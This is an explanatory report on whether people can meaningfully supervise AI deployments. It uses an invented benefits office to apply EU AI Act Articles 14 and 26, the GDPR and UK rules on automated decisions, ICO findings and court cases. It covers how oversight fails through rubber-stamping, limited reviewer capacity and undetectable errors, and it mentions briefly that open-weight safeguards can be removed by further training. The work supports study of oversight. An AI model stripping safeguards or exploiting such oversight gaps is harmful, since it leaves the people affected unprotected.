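# Whether people can meaningfully supervise an AI deployment, and how auditors and regulators can find out

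## What does it mean to supervise an AI system, and when is supervision meaningful?

Human supervision of an AI system means every arrangement by which people keep the system's behaviour acceptable. Laws and company policies depend on it. For instance, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use. A policy document cannot show whether people can effectively oversee a given deployment, or whether they do. The running example is an invented benefits office that handles 10,000 claims a month. An AI system recommends payment or suspension for each claim, and 1% of its recommendations, or 100 a month, are wrong. Four caseworkers review the recommendations, and one of them must sign each recommendation before it takes effect.

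Each caseworker therefore signs 2,500 files a month. A caseworker who spends 150 hours a month only on this work has an average of 3.6 minutes per file. About 25 of those files contain a mistake, and the signatures look the same whether the caseworker finds most of the mistakes or almost none.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "supervision" to cover both control and oversight, two terms that writers on AI governance often use interchangeably. The paper draws on management research to distinguish them. In that research, control is the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, and oversight is watching what others do. In the paper, control covers the operational measures people take before or while a system runs to prevent a failure. Oversight covers review after the fact, along with management and governance work. It detects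 failures, corrects them, or gives somebody a reason to avoid the next one.

They then distinguish active from passive oversight. In active oversight, people watch or test the system while the work goes on, and step in. In passive oversight, people step in only when an alert, a complaint or a scheduled review gives them cause. Both kinds can be preventive (they stop a harm) or remedial (they repair one). Passive oversight can also be non-reactive, meaning that it leaves the particular failure uncorrected but provides a lesson or an incentive. The benefits office could have measures of every kind.

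| Measure in the benefits office | Class | What it does about a wrongful suspension |
|---|---|---|
| The software cannot suspend a claim while a required document is missing | Control (technical) | Blocks one known kind of error |
| A caseworker signs before a recommendation takes effect | Control (human) | Prevents the suspension, if the caseworker recognises the error |
| Testers try misleading files on the system before launch | Active oversight, preventive | Finds weaknesses that the developer can then fix |
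| A senior caseworker goes through each day's suspensions and reverses bad ones | Active oversight, remedial | Restores the payment within a day |
| An alert reaches the manager when suspensions jump, and the manager pauses the system | Passive oversight, preventive | Limits how many more claimants lose money |
| A claimant appeals and a caseworker reopens the file | Passive oversight, remedial | Corrects the decision weeks later, for those who appeal |
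| The office publishes a yearly count of wrongful suspensions | Passive oversight, non-reactive | Returns no money, but gives managers a reason to do better |

The border between the two halves is less firm than the table suggests. Preventive oversight always needs a control behind it, as Manheim and Homewood concede. The alert about suspensions, for example, is worthless if the manager cannot pause the system. The border also depends on what one counts as part of the system. In their example, a human quality inspector on an automated production line can be described as overseeing the line from outside or as part of a single system with it. Similarly, if an office counts the four caseworkers as part of the system, it should report the error rate of the signed decisions. If it counts them as outside reviewers, it should report separate error rates for the software and the caseworkers. The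 office may choose either description, but it has to state its choice so that an assessor knows which error rate is being reported.

### In, on and after the loop

A second set of terms describes where the person stands in relation to each decision. A human in the loop must make or approve the decision before it takes effect, as in the benefits office. If the caseworkers were on the loop instead, recommendations would take effect automatically at the end of each day unless a caseworker stopped them. If they were after the loop, they would review suspensions after the money had stopped.

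Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They see a difference in kind, whereas an older scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" directly next to "the human has a limited time to veto", as though they differed only in degree. A week of staff illness at the benefits office would show the difference. With a gate, unsigned claims would pile up and people entitled to money would wait for it, while with a switch, every recommendation would go through, including the wrong ones. Whether the review comes before the effect matters more than how much time passes. If the office holds a batch until Friday and reviews it before release, the review still comes before the effect, while a check made ten minutes after a payment has stopped comes after it.

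*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval in the loop as the strongest arrangement but also the slowest, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Monitoring on the loop is more efficient but relies on vigilance, which decays. People "over the loop" set objectives and review aggregate results, an approach that scales well but finds individual harm late. The text recommends combining these positions according to the stakes. The benefits office might require a signature for suspensions, where a mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent, and let most payments run under monitoring.

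Baum and Laux go further and argue that signing does not in itself make someone an overseer. A person whose action the process needs in order to run is part of that process, and has less of the critical distance that oversight requires. Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion by classifying human approval as control rather than oversight. The practical remedy is to have someone else oversee the system at another level. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, they study the system's behaviour over many cases and redesign or retrain it. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. Some faults are visible only from the systemic layer. If the system suspended claimants with foreign documents twice as often as others with the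 same income, a caseworker could not tell from any single file.

### Four conditions for the person who signs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a person needs in order to supervise effectively. They use "oversight" broadly, to include real-time intervention, and treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They argue that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), the person knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), the person is able to carry the action out (self-control), and the person wants to (fitting intentions). They hold that someone is effective in the role if and only if all four conditions are met. The benefits office could collect every signature and still fail any of these conditions.

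A supervisor has epistemic access when they know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Suppose the system has mistaken last year's payslip for this year's and recommends suspension for excess income. The caseworker's screen shows a name, a recommendation and a confidence score, while the payslip is in another database that takes several minutes to open. The caseworker sees nothing odd and signs. The order in which information arrives also matters, because people who see a system's output first tend to notice the facts that agree with it. Sterz and colleagues mention, as one possible remedy, showing reviewers the output only after they have made up their own minds. A second reviewer helps when the first merely overlooked something but, as Manheim and Homewood point out, not when reviewers lack the understanding to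 recognise that kind of failure.

Causal power is the power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In the benefits office, the screen might offer "approve" and "reject", while the payment software treats any closed file as approved and stores the rejection as a comment. A caseworker who spotted the payslip error and rejected the file would then not change the outcome. How much power is enough depends on the setting. For a tool that ranks university applicants, they suggest, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. A factory robot may need a stop button.

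Self-control means that the person supervising can decide on any course open to them and follow it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues count supervision as ineffective if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A caseworker who signs about 125 files a day, of which one or two are wrong, has much the same trouble staying attentive by mid-afternoon.

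The remaining condition, fitting intentions, can fail even when no one is lazy or means harm. Suppose management ranks caseworkers by files closed and requires a written report for every override but none for an agreement. A caseworker with a vague doubt about a file then has two reasons not to override the system. Sterz and colleagues describe this effect of reporting duties, as well as the conflict facing a recruiter who must both find the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the ranking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job design. It argues that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions but can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating.

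These conditions are more useful for identifying bad supervision than for confirming good supervision. An assessor who discovers that the "reject" button doesn't work can conclude that supervision is ineffective, but one who finds all four conditions reasonably well met still doesn't know how many of the 100 monthly errors the caseworkers catch. Sterz and colleagues' definition relies heavily on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". They chose these words deliberately, because settings differ and effectiveness comes in degrees, but they don't specify how much effectiveness is enough. Gaube and colleagues instead define effectiveness by its result, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. The two definitions are probably best used together, because an assessor who finds a poor result can then check the conditions for the cause.

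### Presence, improvement and acceptable risk

Claims about human supervision tend to conflate whether a person is present, whether that person improves outcomes, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A rota and a log of signatures show only that supervisors were present. Manheim and Homewood write that merely stating that a human is in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision. Gaube and colleagues add that the presence of supervisors may create an illusion of control.

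To tell whether the caseworkers improve outcomes, we have to compare the results with what would have happened without them, including any harm they do. Suppose they catch 40 of the 100 errors and wrongly reverse 20 of the 9,900 correct recommendations. Wrong decisions fall from 100 to 80. If they catch the same 40 but wrongly reverse 70, wrong decisions rise to 130. Seventy is only 0.7% of the correct recommendations, so when errors are this rare, reviewers who are slightly too suspicious can add more errors than they remove. This count is crude because it gives a wrongful payment, which the office may recover, the same weight as a wrongful suspension that ends in an eviction. A reviewer who prevents a few such suspensions may be doing good work even if they allow many more wrongful payments.

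Even in the better case, there are still 80 wrong decisions a month, and no measurement can establish whether that is tolerable. Participants in a 2025 research seminar concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Baum and Laux likewise see no ground truth for "safe enough". Caseworkers could therefore improve outcomes and still leave a risk that nobody should accept. Conversely, the risk may be acceptable without supervision. Manheim and Homewood mention an AI text-adventure game as one that its makers arguably need not supervise, though they caution that developers find it easy to call their own products harmless. For a deployment that does rely on people, it seems reasonable to reserve "meaningful" for supervision that evidence shows to improve outcomes and to reduce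 the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

Several parties share the work of answering these questions, including the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Under the EU AI Act, as Langer and colleagues summarise it, the provider decides which measures are suitable and either builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, and the deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. In the example, the supplier decides whether the payslip appears on the screen, and the office sets the 3.6 minutes and the ranking by files closed. Neither can assess outcomes alone, because the supplier knows how the software performed in its own tests and the office knows what its caseworkers did with the results.

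An assessor (an internal or external auditor, a certification body or a regulator) then judges the case they present. Manheim and Homewood place the burden of argument on the developer or deployer, who should document, for each risk, which measure addresses it, what the measure depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. They also hold that developers alone cannot define what counts as sufficient. The benefits office may propose that 80 wrong decisions a month are acceptable, but outsiders must be able to examine and reject that proposal.

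Error counts leave out some of what people want from supervision. Langer and colleagues list autonomy and accountability among its possible aims, along with reducing risk. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites the philosopher Linda Eggert, who counts dignity and responsibility among the problems with the popular notion of "meaningful human control". A claimant may want a person to have considered the case and to answer for the decision, even if the software alone would have made fewer errors. A person's signature guarantees neither. Gaube and colleagues note that organisations sometimes make individual supervisors scapegoats for a failure. In the research behind *Don't blame me* (2026), which involved a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This fits the analysis of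 Sterz and colleagues, who base moral responsibility on causal power, epistemic access and self-control together. On that account, the caseworker whose "reject" button did not work is not responsible for failing to stop the suspension, even though the caseworker's name is on the file.

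## What do laws and regulators require, and how have they judged real cases?

European law raises two questions about the caseworker's signature. Under the EU AI Act, the question is whether people can oversee the system effectively. Under data protection law, it is whether a person really took part in a decision or the software made it alone. The answers can differ for the same deployment. An office that pays claims automatically and monitors the payments well might satisfy the AI Act, but each payment would still be an automated decision under data protection law.

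### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The Act's supervision duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists deciding who is entitled to public benefits as a high-risk use, which covers the system in the benefits office. The four caseworkers do not change this, because the European Commission's draft position is that human involvement does not remove high-risk status. Otherwise, a provider could avoid most of the Act by having a person sign off. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but it never exempts systems that profile people, and a tool that assesses claimants' finances probably does.

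Article 14 has five paragraphs in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Paragraph 1 requires the system's design, including its interface, to allow effective oversight. In the Act, "oversight" includes overriding an output and stopping the system, which Manheim and Homewood would call control. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

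Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and built-in measures are expected only where they are technically feasible. In the benefits office, the supplier could make the screen display the payslip or instruct caseworkers to open it before they sign. Both would address the same risk in theory, but a caseworker with 3.6 minutes per file may well sign without opening the payslip.

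Paragraph 4 lists what the people who supervise must be able to do.

| Article 14(4) | What the supervisor must be able to do | How the benefits office could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Nobody has told the caseworkers that the system sometimes misreads old payslips |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | The training never mentions it |
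| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Caseworkers read a confidence score of 90 as a 90% chance of being right, which nobody has checked |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The payment software stores a rejection as a comment |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | The manager can stop the system only by stopping every payment |

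These items overlap with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. Items (a) and (c) concern what the supervisor knows, and (d) and (e) concern the supervisor's power to change the outcome. The items barely cover motives, so an office could rank caseworkers by files closed and require a written report on every override without directly breaching any of the five.

The list also covers what supervisors must be able to do, but it does not set how often they must succeed. The provider has to supply the system so that supervisors "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. Item (b), on automation bias, is the clearest example, because a caseworker may know all about the bias and still sign 24 of the 25 wrong files they receive in a month.

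Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a street against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The second check helps most when the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, both will then confirm only about one in a hundred. But the second check may add almost nothing if the same blurred photograph misleads them both.

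This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 26, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's own duties. The benefits office must follow the provider's instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". An August 2026 copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu has the same wording, so this summer's amendments did not change it. "Support" is probably the most useful word here for an assessor, because a caseworker who has 3.6 minutes per file, with a payslip in another database, could fairly claim to lack it. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

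The office must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in their cases. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. An office that never looks for errors its caseworkers missed will rarely have reason to suspect such a risk, so this duty will rarely take effect there.

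None of these duties binds the benefits office yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

### The draft standard

The Act does not explain what "effectively overseen" means in engineering terms. European standards bodies are trying to do so in a draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Providers who follow the standard would be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but only if the Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal.

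Judging by its table of contents, DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) seems more practical than Article 14. It has clauses on reaction timeframes, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It sorts measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no category for approval before a decision takes effect, although it deals separately with the review of biometric matches. The lack of such a category fits Baum and Laux's distinction between signing and overseeing.

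The draft also has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a test would go further, but its value would depend largely on who runs it. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which in the example mainly means the supplier. A supplier could test its screen on rested volunteers and learn little about caseworkers who have already signed 100 files that day.

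### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Data protection law already applies to the benefits office. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions when the person explicitly consents, when the decision is necessary for a contract, or when the law authorises it.

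A decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a person was genuinely involved in making it. Human sign-off does not provide a similar exemption from the AI Act. Organisations therefore have an incentive to claim genuine involvement under the GDPR, and regulators have to find out whether the claim is true.

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test is stricter than the wording on an older page by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, which described a solely automated process as one that "excludes any human influence on the outcome" (ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*). Read literally, the older wording would let almost any human contribution take a decision outside the rule. The ICO regards the new wording as a clarification,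 because it had long said in its guidance that rubber-stamping a decision did not count as human involvement (ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*).

The same reform made automation easier. The old restrictions now apply only to decisions that rest at least partly on special category data, such as health information. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it provides safeguards, including telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. A benefits office that handles disability claims would often hold health data and would still need one of the narrower legal grounds.

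The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, sets out criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). Reviewers should assess each decision about a person while the result can still change, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They also need enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data behind the decision. The ICO does not accept ad hoc spot-checks, because they leave some decisions unchecked, and it does not count designing the system as meaningful involvement. It also tells organisations to record how reviewers were involved.

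The guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists delivering "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions among its next steps. A statutory code of practice is also still to come, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). For now, the draft is good evidence of how the ICO would approach a case, but an assessor should not treat it as settled.

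*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises matching supervision to the stakes. Suppose a British benefits office does this by requiring a caseworker's signature for suspensions but letting payments go out under monitoring alone. Under the ICO's draft criteria, each unreviewed payment would be a solely automated decision, because granting a benefit has a legal effect. This would be lawful with the right grounds and safeguards. Suspensions would fall outside the rules on solely automated decisions only if caseworkers actually weighed each file.

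Reviewing a decision after it has taken effect does not count as human involvement in making it, however thorough the review is. A careful weekly study of 200 completed cases might reveal a software fault that people signing off thousands of individual decisions would miss, but those 200 decisions would be no less automated in law.

### Uber's reviewers in Amsterdam

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud after its software flagged suspicious activity. The company maintained that specialists in its risk team had then investigated and made the decisions themselves. A lower court accepted this account in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a symbolic act.

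The court ruled against Uber on this point largely because the drivers disputed its description of the review process and Uber could not substantiate it. Uber had not spoken to the drivers in person before deactivating them, and it had not explained its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. The ruling leaves open whether anyone at Uber studied the files.

If a claimant took the benefits office to court, a written procedure and signatures would be weak evidence. Better evidence would show what the caseworker looked at, what the claimant had a chance to say, and some cases in which the review changed the result. A fine may be at stake as well as the single decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

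### Recruiters who skip the low scores

The ICO reached a similar view of recruitment in March 2026. Its report *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who talked to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Many used software that scores applicants for "fit". Most thought the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

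The ICO was persuaded by frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. In the ICO's case study, software marks candidates green, amber or red, and a manager has been trained to review all of them. The manager reads the green candidates' answers and some of the amber ones, then glances at the red candidates and rejects them. According to the ICO, those rejections are solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

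Human involvement can therefore be real for one applicant and absent for the next, even with the same manager in the same process. Average review time would hide this difference. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and five seconds on each of 80 red ones averages about two minutes per candidate, which could pass for careful review. An assessor has to break down the review times by what the system recommended. The same split could develop in the benefits office if caseworkers read the files with low confidence scores and accepted the others without reading them. Nobody would then check a payslip that the system had misread but given a high score.

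Giving every application equal attention takes a lot of time. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles and so must reject about 99% of applicants at some stage. Reading each application for five minutes would take over 830 hours, more than five months' work for one person. The ICO observed a tension between efficiency and human involvement, most noticeably in rejections. It lets employers choose whether to involve a person meaningfully in every decision or to accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards this requires. The second option may be more honest for an employer who cannot spare the 830 hours.

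The ICO's evidence is limited. The employers came forward voluntarily, and the regulator stresses that it did not audit or investigate them. It names no employers or tools and does not say how many employers it means by "most" or "many". It also did not study outcomes, so we cannot tell how many rejected applicants a careful reader would have kept. The ICO mentions a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. This is consistent with the ICO's evidence, but the survey comes from a vendor and its data are self-reported.

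The court and the ICO asked whether a person had really considered the case, but neither measured whether reviewers were good at finding mistakes. A manager who carefully read every red candidate's answers, yet agreed with the software each time it was wrong, would probably still be meaningfully involved under data protection law.

### Doubts about the human in the loop

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by the UK Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee also wants Parliament to strengthen the safeguards around automated decisions. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee believes that having a person present should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result properly.

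A requirement of independence could be hard to meet. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) reads the committee as asking for a reviewer who can form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. A caseworker who sees "suspend" before opening the file may fall short. If Parliament adopted this requirement, offices might have to delay showing the recommendation, the remedy that Sterz and colleagues mention, which would add time to each file. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment within the time available.

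Crick also cites a 2022 review in which Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often assign people tasks that empirical evidence suggests they cannot perform reliably, and that the policies may falsely reassure people about flawed systems. If he is right, a law that merely requires more human involvement could make matters worse.

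The committee also thinks the law gives large developers too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. The benefits office, for example, can train its caseworkers and give them more time, but it cannot rewrite the software that misreads payslips. The committee has made recommendations, but the law has not changed. The government was due to reply by 14 November 2026, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*.

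Officials at the Bank of England and at the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have also questioned whether a human in the loop is an effective safeguard. Their main concern is the stability of markets rather than individual rights. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 uses annual audits, which focus on the organisation rather than the single reviewer. How much an audit can establish depends on how independent the auditor is and what they measure.

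### No required detection rate

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR, its UK successor and the ICO's draft criteria set no minimum detection rate, the share of errors that supervisors must notice in the cases they review. The draft standard may yet set one, but its table of contents has no heading for a detection rate or a pass mark, so any such figure would have to appear in another clause, most likely the one on testing for automation bias.

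Two hypothetical benefits offices each receive 100 wrong recommendations a month from an AI system. Both have trained their caseworkers, have a working "reject" button and keep their logs for six months. Their caseworkers open every file and record their reasons. One office catches 80 of the errors and the other catches 10, so 20 errors a month reach claimants in the first office and 90 in the second. An assessor who used the legal requirements as a checklist might give both offices the same result. To tell them apart, the assessor would have to test how caseworkers handle known errors.

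Lawmakers have some reason not to set a minimum detection rate. Article 14 covers systems as different as exam proctoring and border control, and it expressly ties oversight measures to risk and context. A caseworker could also meet any minimum by rejecting every recommendation. A sensible threshold would therefore need to limit false alarms too, and it should probably give more weight to wrongful suspensions than to wrongful payments.

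For now, the office and its assessor have to choose the threshold. Both the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) and the stated aim of preventing or minimising risks give the assessor grounds to ask for a measured result. An office that catches 10 errors in 100 would struggle to call its oversight effective. The Act doesn't specify whether catching 60 is enough, so the assessor would have to argue the point from the harm caused by the 40 missed errors.

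## Which deployments cannot be supervised, whatever the design?

Testing caseworkers on known errors takes time, and for some deployments an assessor can predict that they will fail because nobody in their position could succeed. Manheim and Homewood set out what each form of supervision depends on and conclude that meaningful supervision of some systems may not be possible. An assessor can check most of these prerequisites before any testing by asking five questions about the deployment.

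| Question | What fails if the answer is no | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Does harm take longer to arrive than a person needs to notice, understand and act? | A human on the loop, who steps in too late | Approval before effect, if the process can wait; hard technical limits; later repair |
| Can a reviewer recognise the errors? | Human review of every kind | Hard technical limits; automated tests of specified behaviour |
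| Do the reviewers have enough hours? | A human in the loop, who signs without checking | Full review of fewer decisions; samples that expose recurring faults |
| Can someone reverse the harm? | A human after the loop, who can only learn from the failure | Any measure that prevents the harm |
| Can someone specify in advance what the system may do? | Hard technical limits, which leave gaps | Human judgment, if the other answers allow it |

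Time to harm is the time between a system's error and the harm it causes. A person's response time includes any hours when nobody is on duty. Suppose the benefits office put its caseworkers on the loop, so that suspensions took effect unless someone stopped them. If the system wrongly suspended a claim at 6 p.m. on Friday and the payment run began at 6 a.m. on Monday, there would be 60 hours to stop the mistake, but no caseworker would be at work during them. Requiring a signature before a suspension took effect would solve this, because the claimant would keep being paid until someone looked at the file.

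Even a timely intervention may do too much damage. Gaube and colleagues therefore count effort, cost and the risk of intervening wrongly when judging whether an intervention is feasible. A manager will probably hesitate if the only way to stop one bad suspension is to stop every payment.

Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as indispensable to all oversight. Sometimes an error doesn't show in the outcomes. They mention predictive policing, where software sends officers to a district, the officers record more crime because they are there to see it, and the records seem to confirm the prediction. In the benefits office, if a wrongly suspended claimant never appeals, the file looks just like one for a correct suspension. To find out whether errors are detectable at all, an assessor could give the most experienced caseworker a few cases with known errors, along with every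 document and no time limit. Ordinary caseworkers are unlikely to find errors that this person misses. Even if this person finds them, the assessor still has to measure how often caseworkers do in practice.

Reversing a decision is easier than reversing its effects. A benefits office can repay a missed month's benefit, but it can't undo an eviction, so the effects of a wrongful suspension may be reversible only for the first two weeks.

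The question about limits matters because technical control has to work without anyone's judgment at the time. According to Manheim and Homewood, such control is enough on its own only if someone has formalised the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits apply. Software can enforce the rule "Never suspend a claim while a required document is missing", but it cannot enforce "Never suspend anyone who is entitled to the money", because software that could reliably check entitlement would not suspend entitled people in the first place.

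A "no" to one of the five questions rarely rules out supervision, but some combinations do. If nobody can specify limits, neither people nor technical controls can prevent the harm when reviewers can't recognise the errors, or when the harm is fast and irreversible and the process can't wait for approval. If a deployment passes on all five questions, its supervisors are worth testing, but they may still fail.

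### The capacity sum

The earlier figure of 3.6 minutes per claim holds only if caseworkers do nothing but review. Suppose that training, meetings and phone calls take up 30 of each caseworker's 150 hours a month. The four caseworkers then have 480 hours a month for review. That is 28,800 minutes, or 2.88 minutes for each of the 10,000 claims. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, because the caseworker has to open the payslip database and compare figures, the four of them can check 1,920 claims a month, or 19%.

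The number of claims the caseworkers can check limits coverage, which is the share of the system's errors that fall within what supervisors review. If they choose their 1,920 claims at random, about 19 of the month's 100 errors will be among them. The other 81 will get through even if the caseworkers catch every error in the claims they check. Checking every claim properly would take 2,500 hours a month, or 21 caseworkers instead of four.

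The result depends heavily on the 15-minute figure. If a proper check takes eight minutes, the caseworkers can cover 36% of claims, and if it takes half an hour, they can cover less than 10%. An assessor should therefore time some complete checks rather than rely on the office's estimate. Caseworkers could properly check every file they sign only if a check took less than three minutes, and the office would have to show that it does.

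The office's procedure requires a signature on all 10,000 claims. Caseworkers who checked properly would leave 8,080 claims unsigned at the end of the month, so they will probably sign faster instead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI agents acting faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before any particular failure. Over time, reviewers in this position may lose the skills they need to review at all.

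*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites an extreme example from Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham. Officers in an active conflict took as little as 20 seconds to approve each output of AI targeting systems, mainly confirming a demographic characteristic. At that speed, the four caseworkers could sign 86,400 claims a month.

### Four contrasting cases

Fuel injection in a car happens too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. At 3,000 revolutions a minute, each cylinder of a four-stroke engine needs fuel 25 times a second. Drivers are still safe because engineers understand the system, can measure its state and can write down its limits in advance. People supervise it earlier, when they design and test those limits.

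Bank fraud can also happen too quickly for a person to stop, but the harm is often reversible. Manheim and Homewood point out that banks catch some fraud in real time and some later, soon enough to reverse the transaction. Later review can then be adequate, provided the bank detects the fraud before the money is out of reach and the cost of correcting it is acceptable. If a thief withdraws the money as cash within an hour, a careful review the next morning may help the bank improve its software but won't recover the money.

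An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream, needs both built-in limits and human supervision. The manufacturer can set a maximum dose and flow rate, which apply however busy the ward is. These limits can't prevent a dose that is within the permitted range but wrong for the patient. A nurse has to notice such errors, and Manheim and Homewood warn that human error, miscommunication and alert fatigue can still lead to failures. If software chose the dose, an assessor would need to find out how quickly a wrong dose of each drug could cause harm, since a nurse who visits every hour can't prevent harm that takes ten minutes.

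A developer may have time to read a language model's code change and be able to undo it, yet fail to see what it will do elsewhere in a large system. Manheim and Homewood consider real-time oversight of such changes not meaningful, because even active developers often don't understand the effects, and some systems no longer have active developers. Their conclusion seems too strong for small changes to familiar code, where a reviewer can spot faults, but more convincing for an old payment system that nobody on the staff wrote. Automated tests and formal proofs can help, but only for behaviour that someone has thought to specify. The effects of changes are even harder to foresee when AI agents do longer work.

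### When supervision is unnecessary

The AI text-adventure game that Manheim and Homewood mention would do badly in the screening, because its makers can't read every conversation or write down every acceptable story in advance. That arguably doesn't matter, since the underlying models already have safeguards against dangerous material and the game itself adds little risk.

The makers should still have to justify this conclusion by naming the worst realistic harm, explaining what already limits it, and comparing the burden of supervision with the risk it would remove. Manheim and Homewood note that "balancing risk and reward" can be an excuse for skipping that analysis.

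The developer also has to specify in the argument who will use the product. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists over-reliance, emotional entanglement and self-harm among the risks of humanlike systems, so a developer who sold the same game as a companion for lonely teenagers would need a new argument.

Developers of open-weight chatbots generally give up supervision altogether, since other people can run the trained models and remove their safeguards by further training. Manheim and Homewood find this reasonable if the developer can argue that certain misuse is impossible, that misuse by others isn't the developer's responsibility, or that the foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits. The second argument is the weakest for an assessor, because it shifts the blame without reducing the harm. Manheim and Homewood expect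 that the position may soon change for the most advanced models.

### Is supervision impossible in principle?

Discussing the paper, Manheim went further and claimed that almost nobody supervises AI well enough to meet its standard, and that in many cases nobody could. He did not present a survey of deployments. Part of his complaint is that organisations don't explain how their supervision works, but they may still be supervising their AI even though that evidence is missing.

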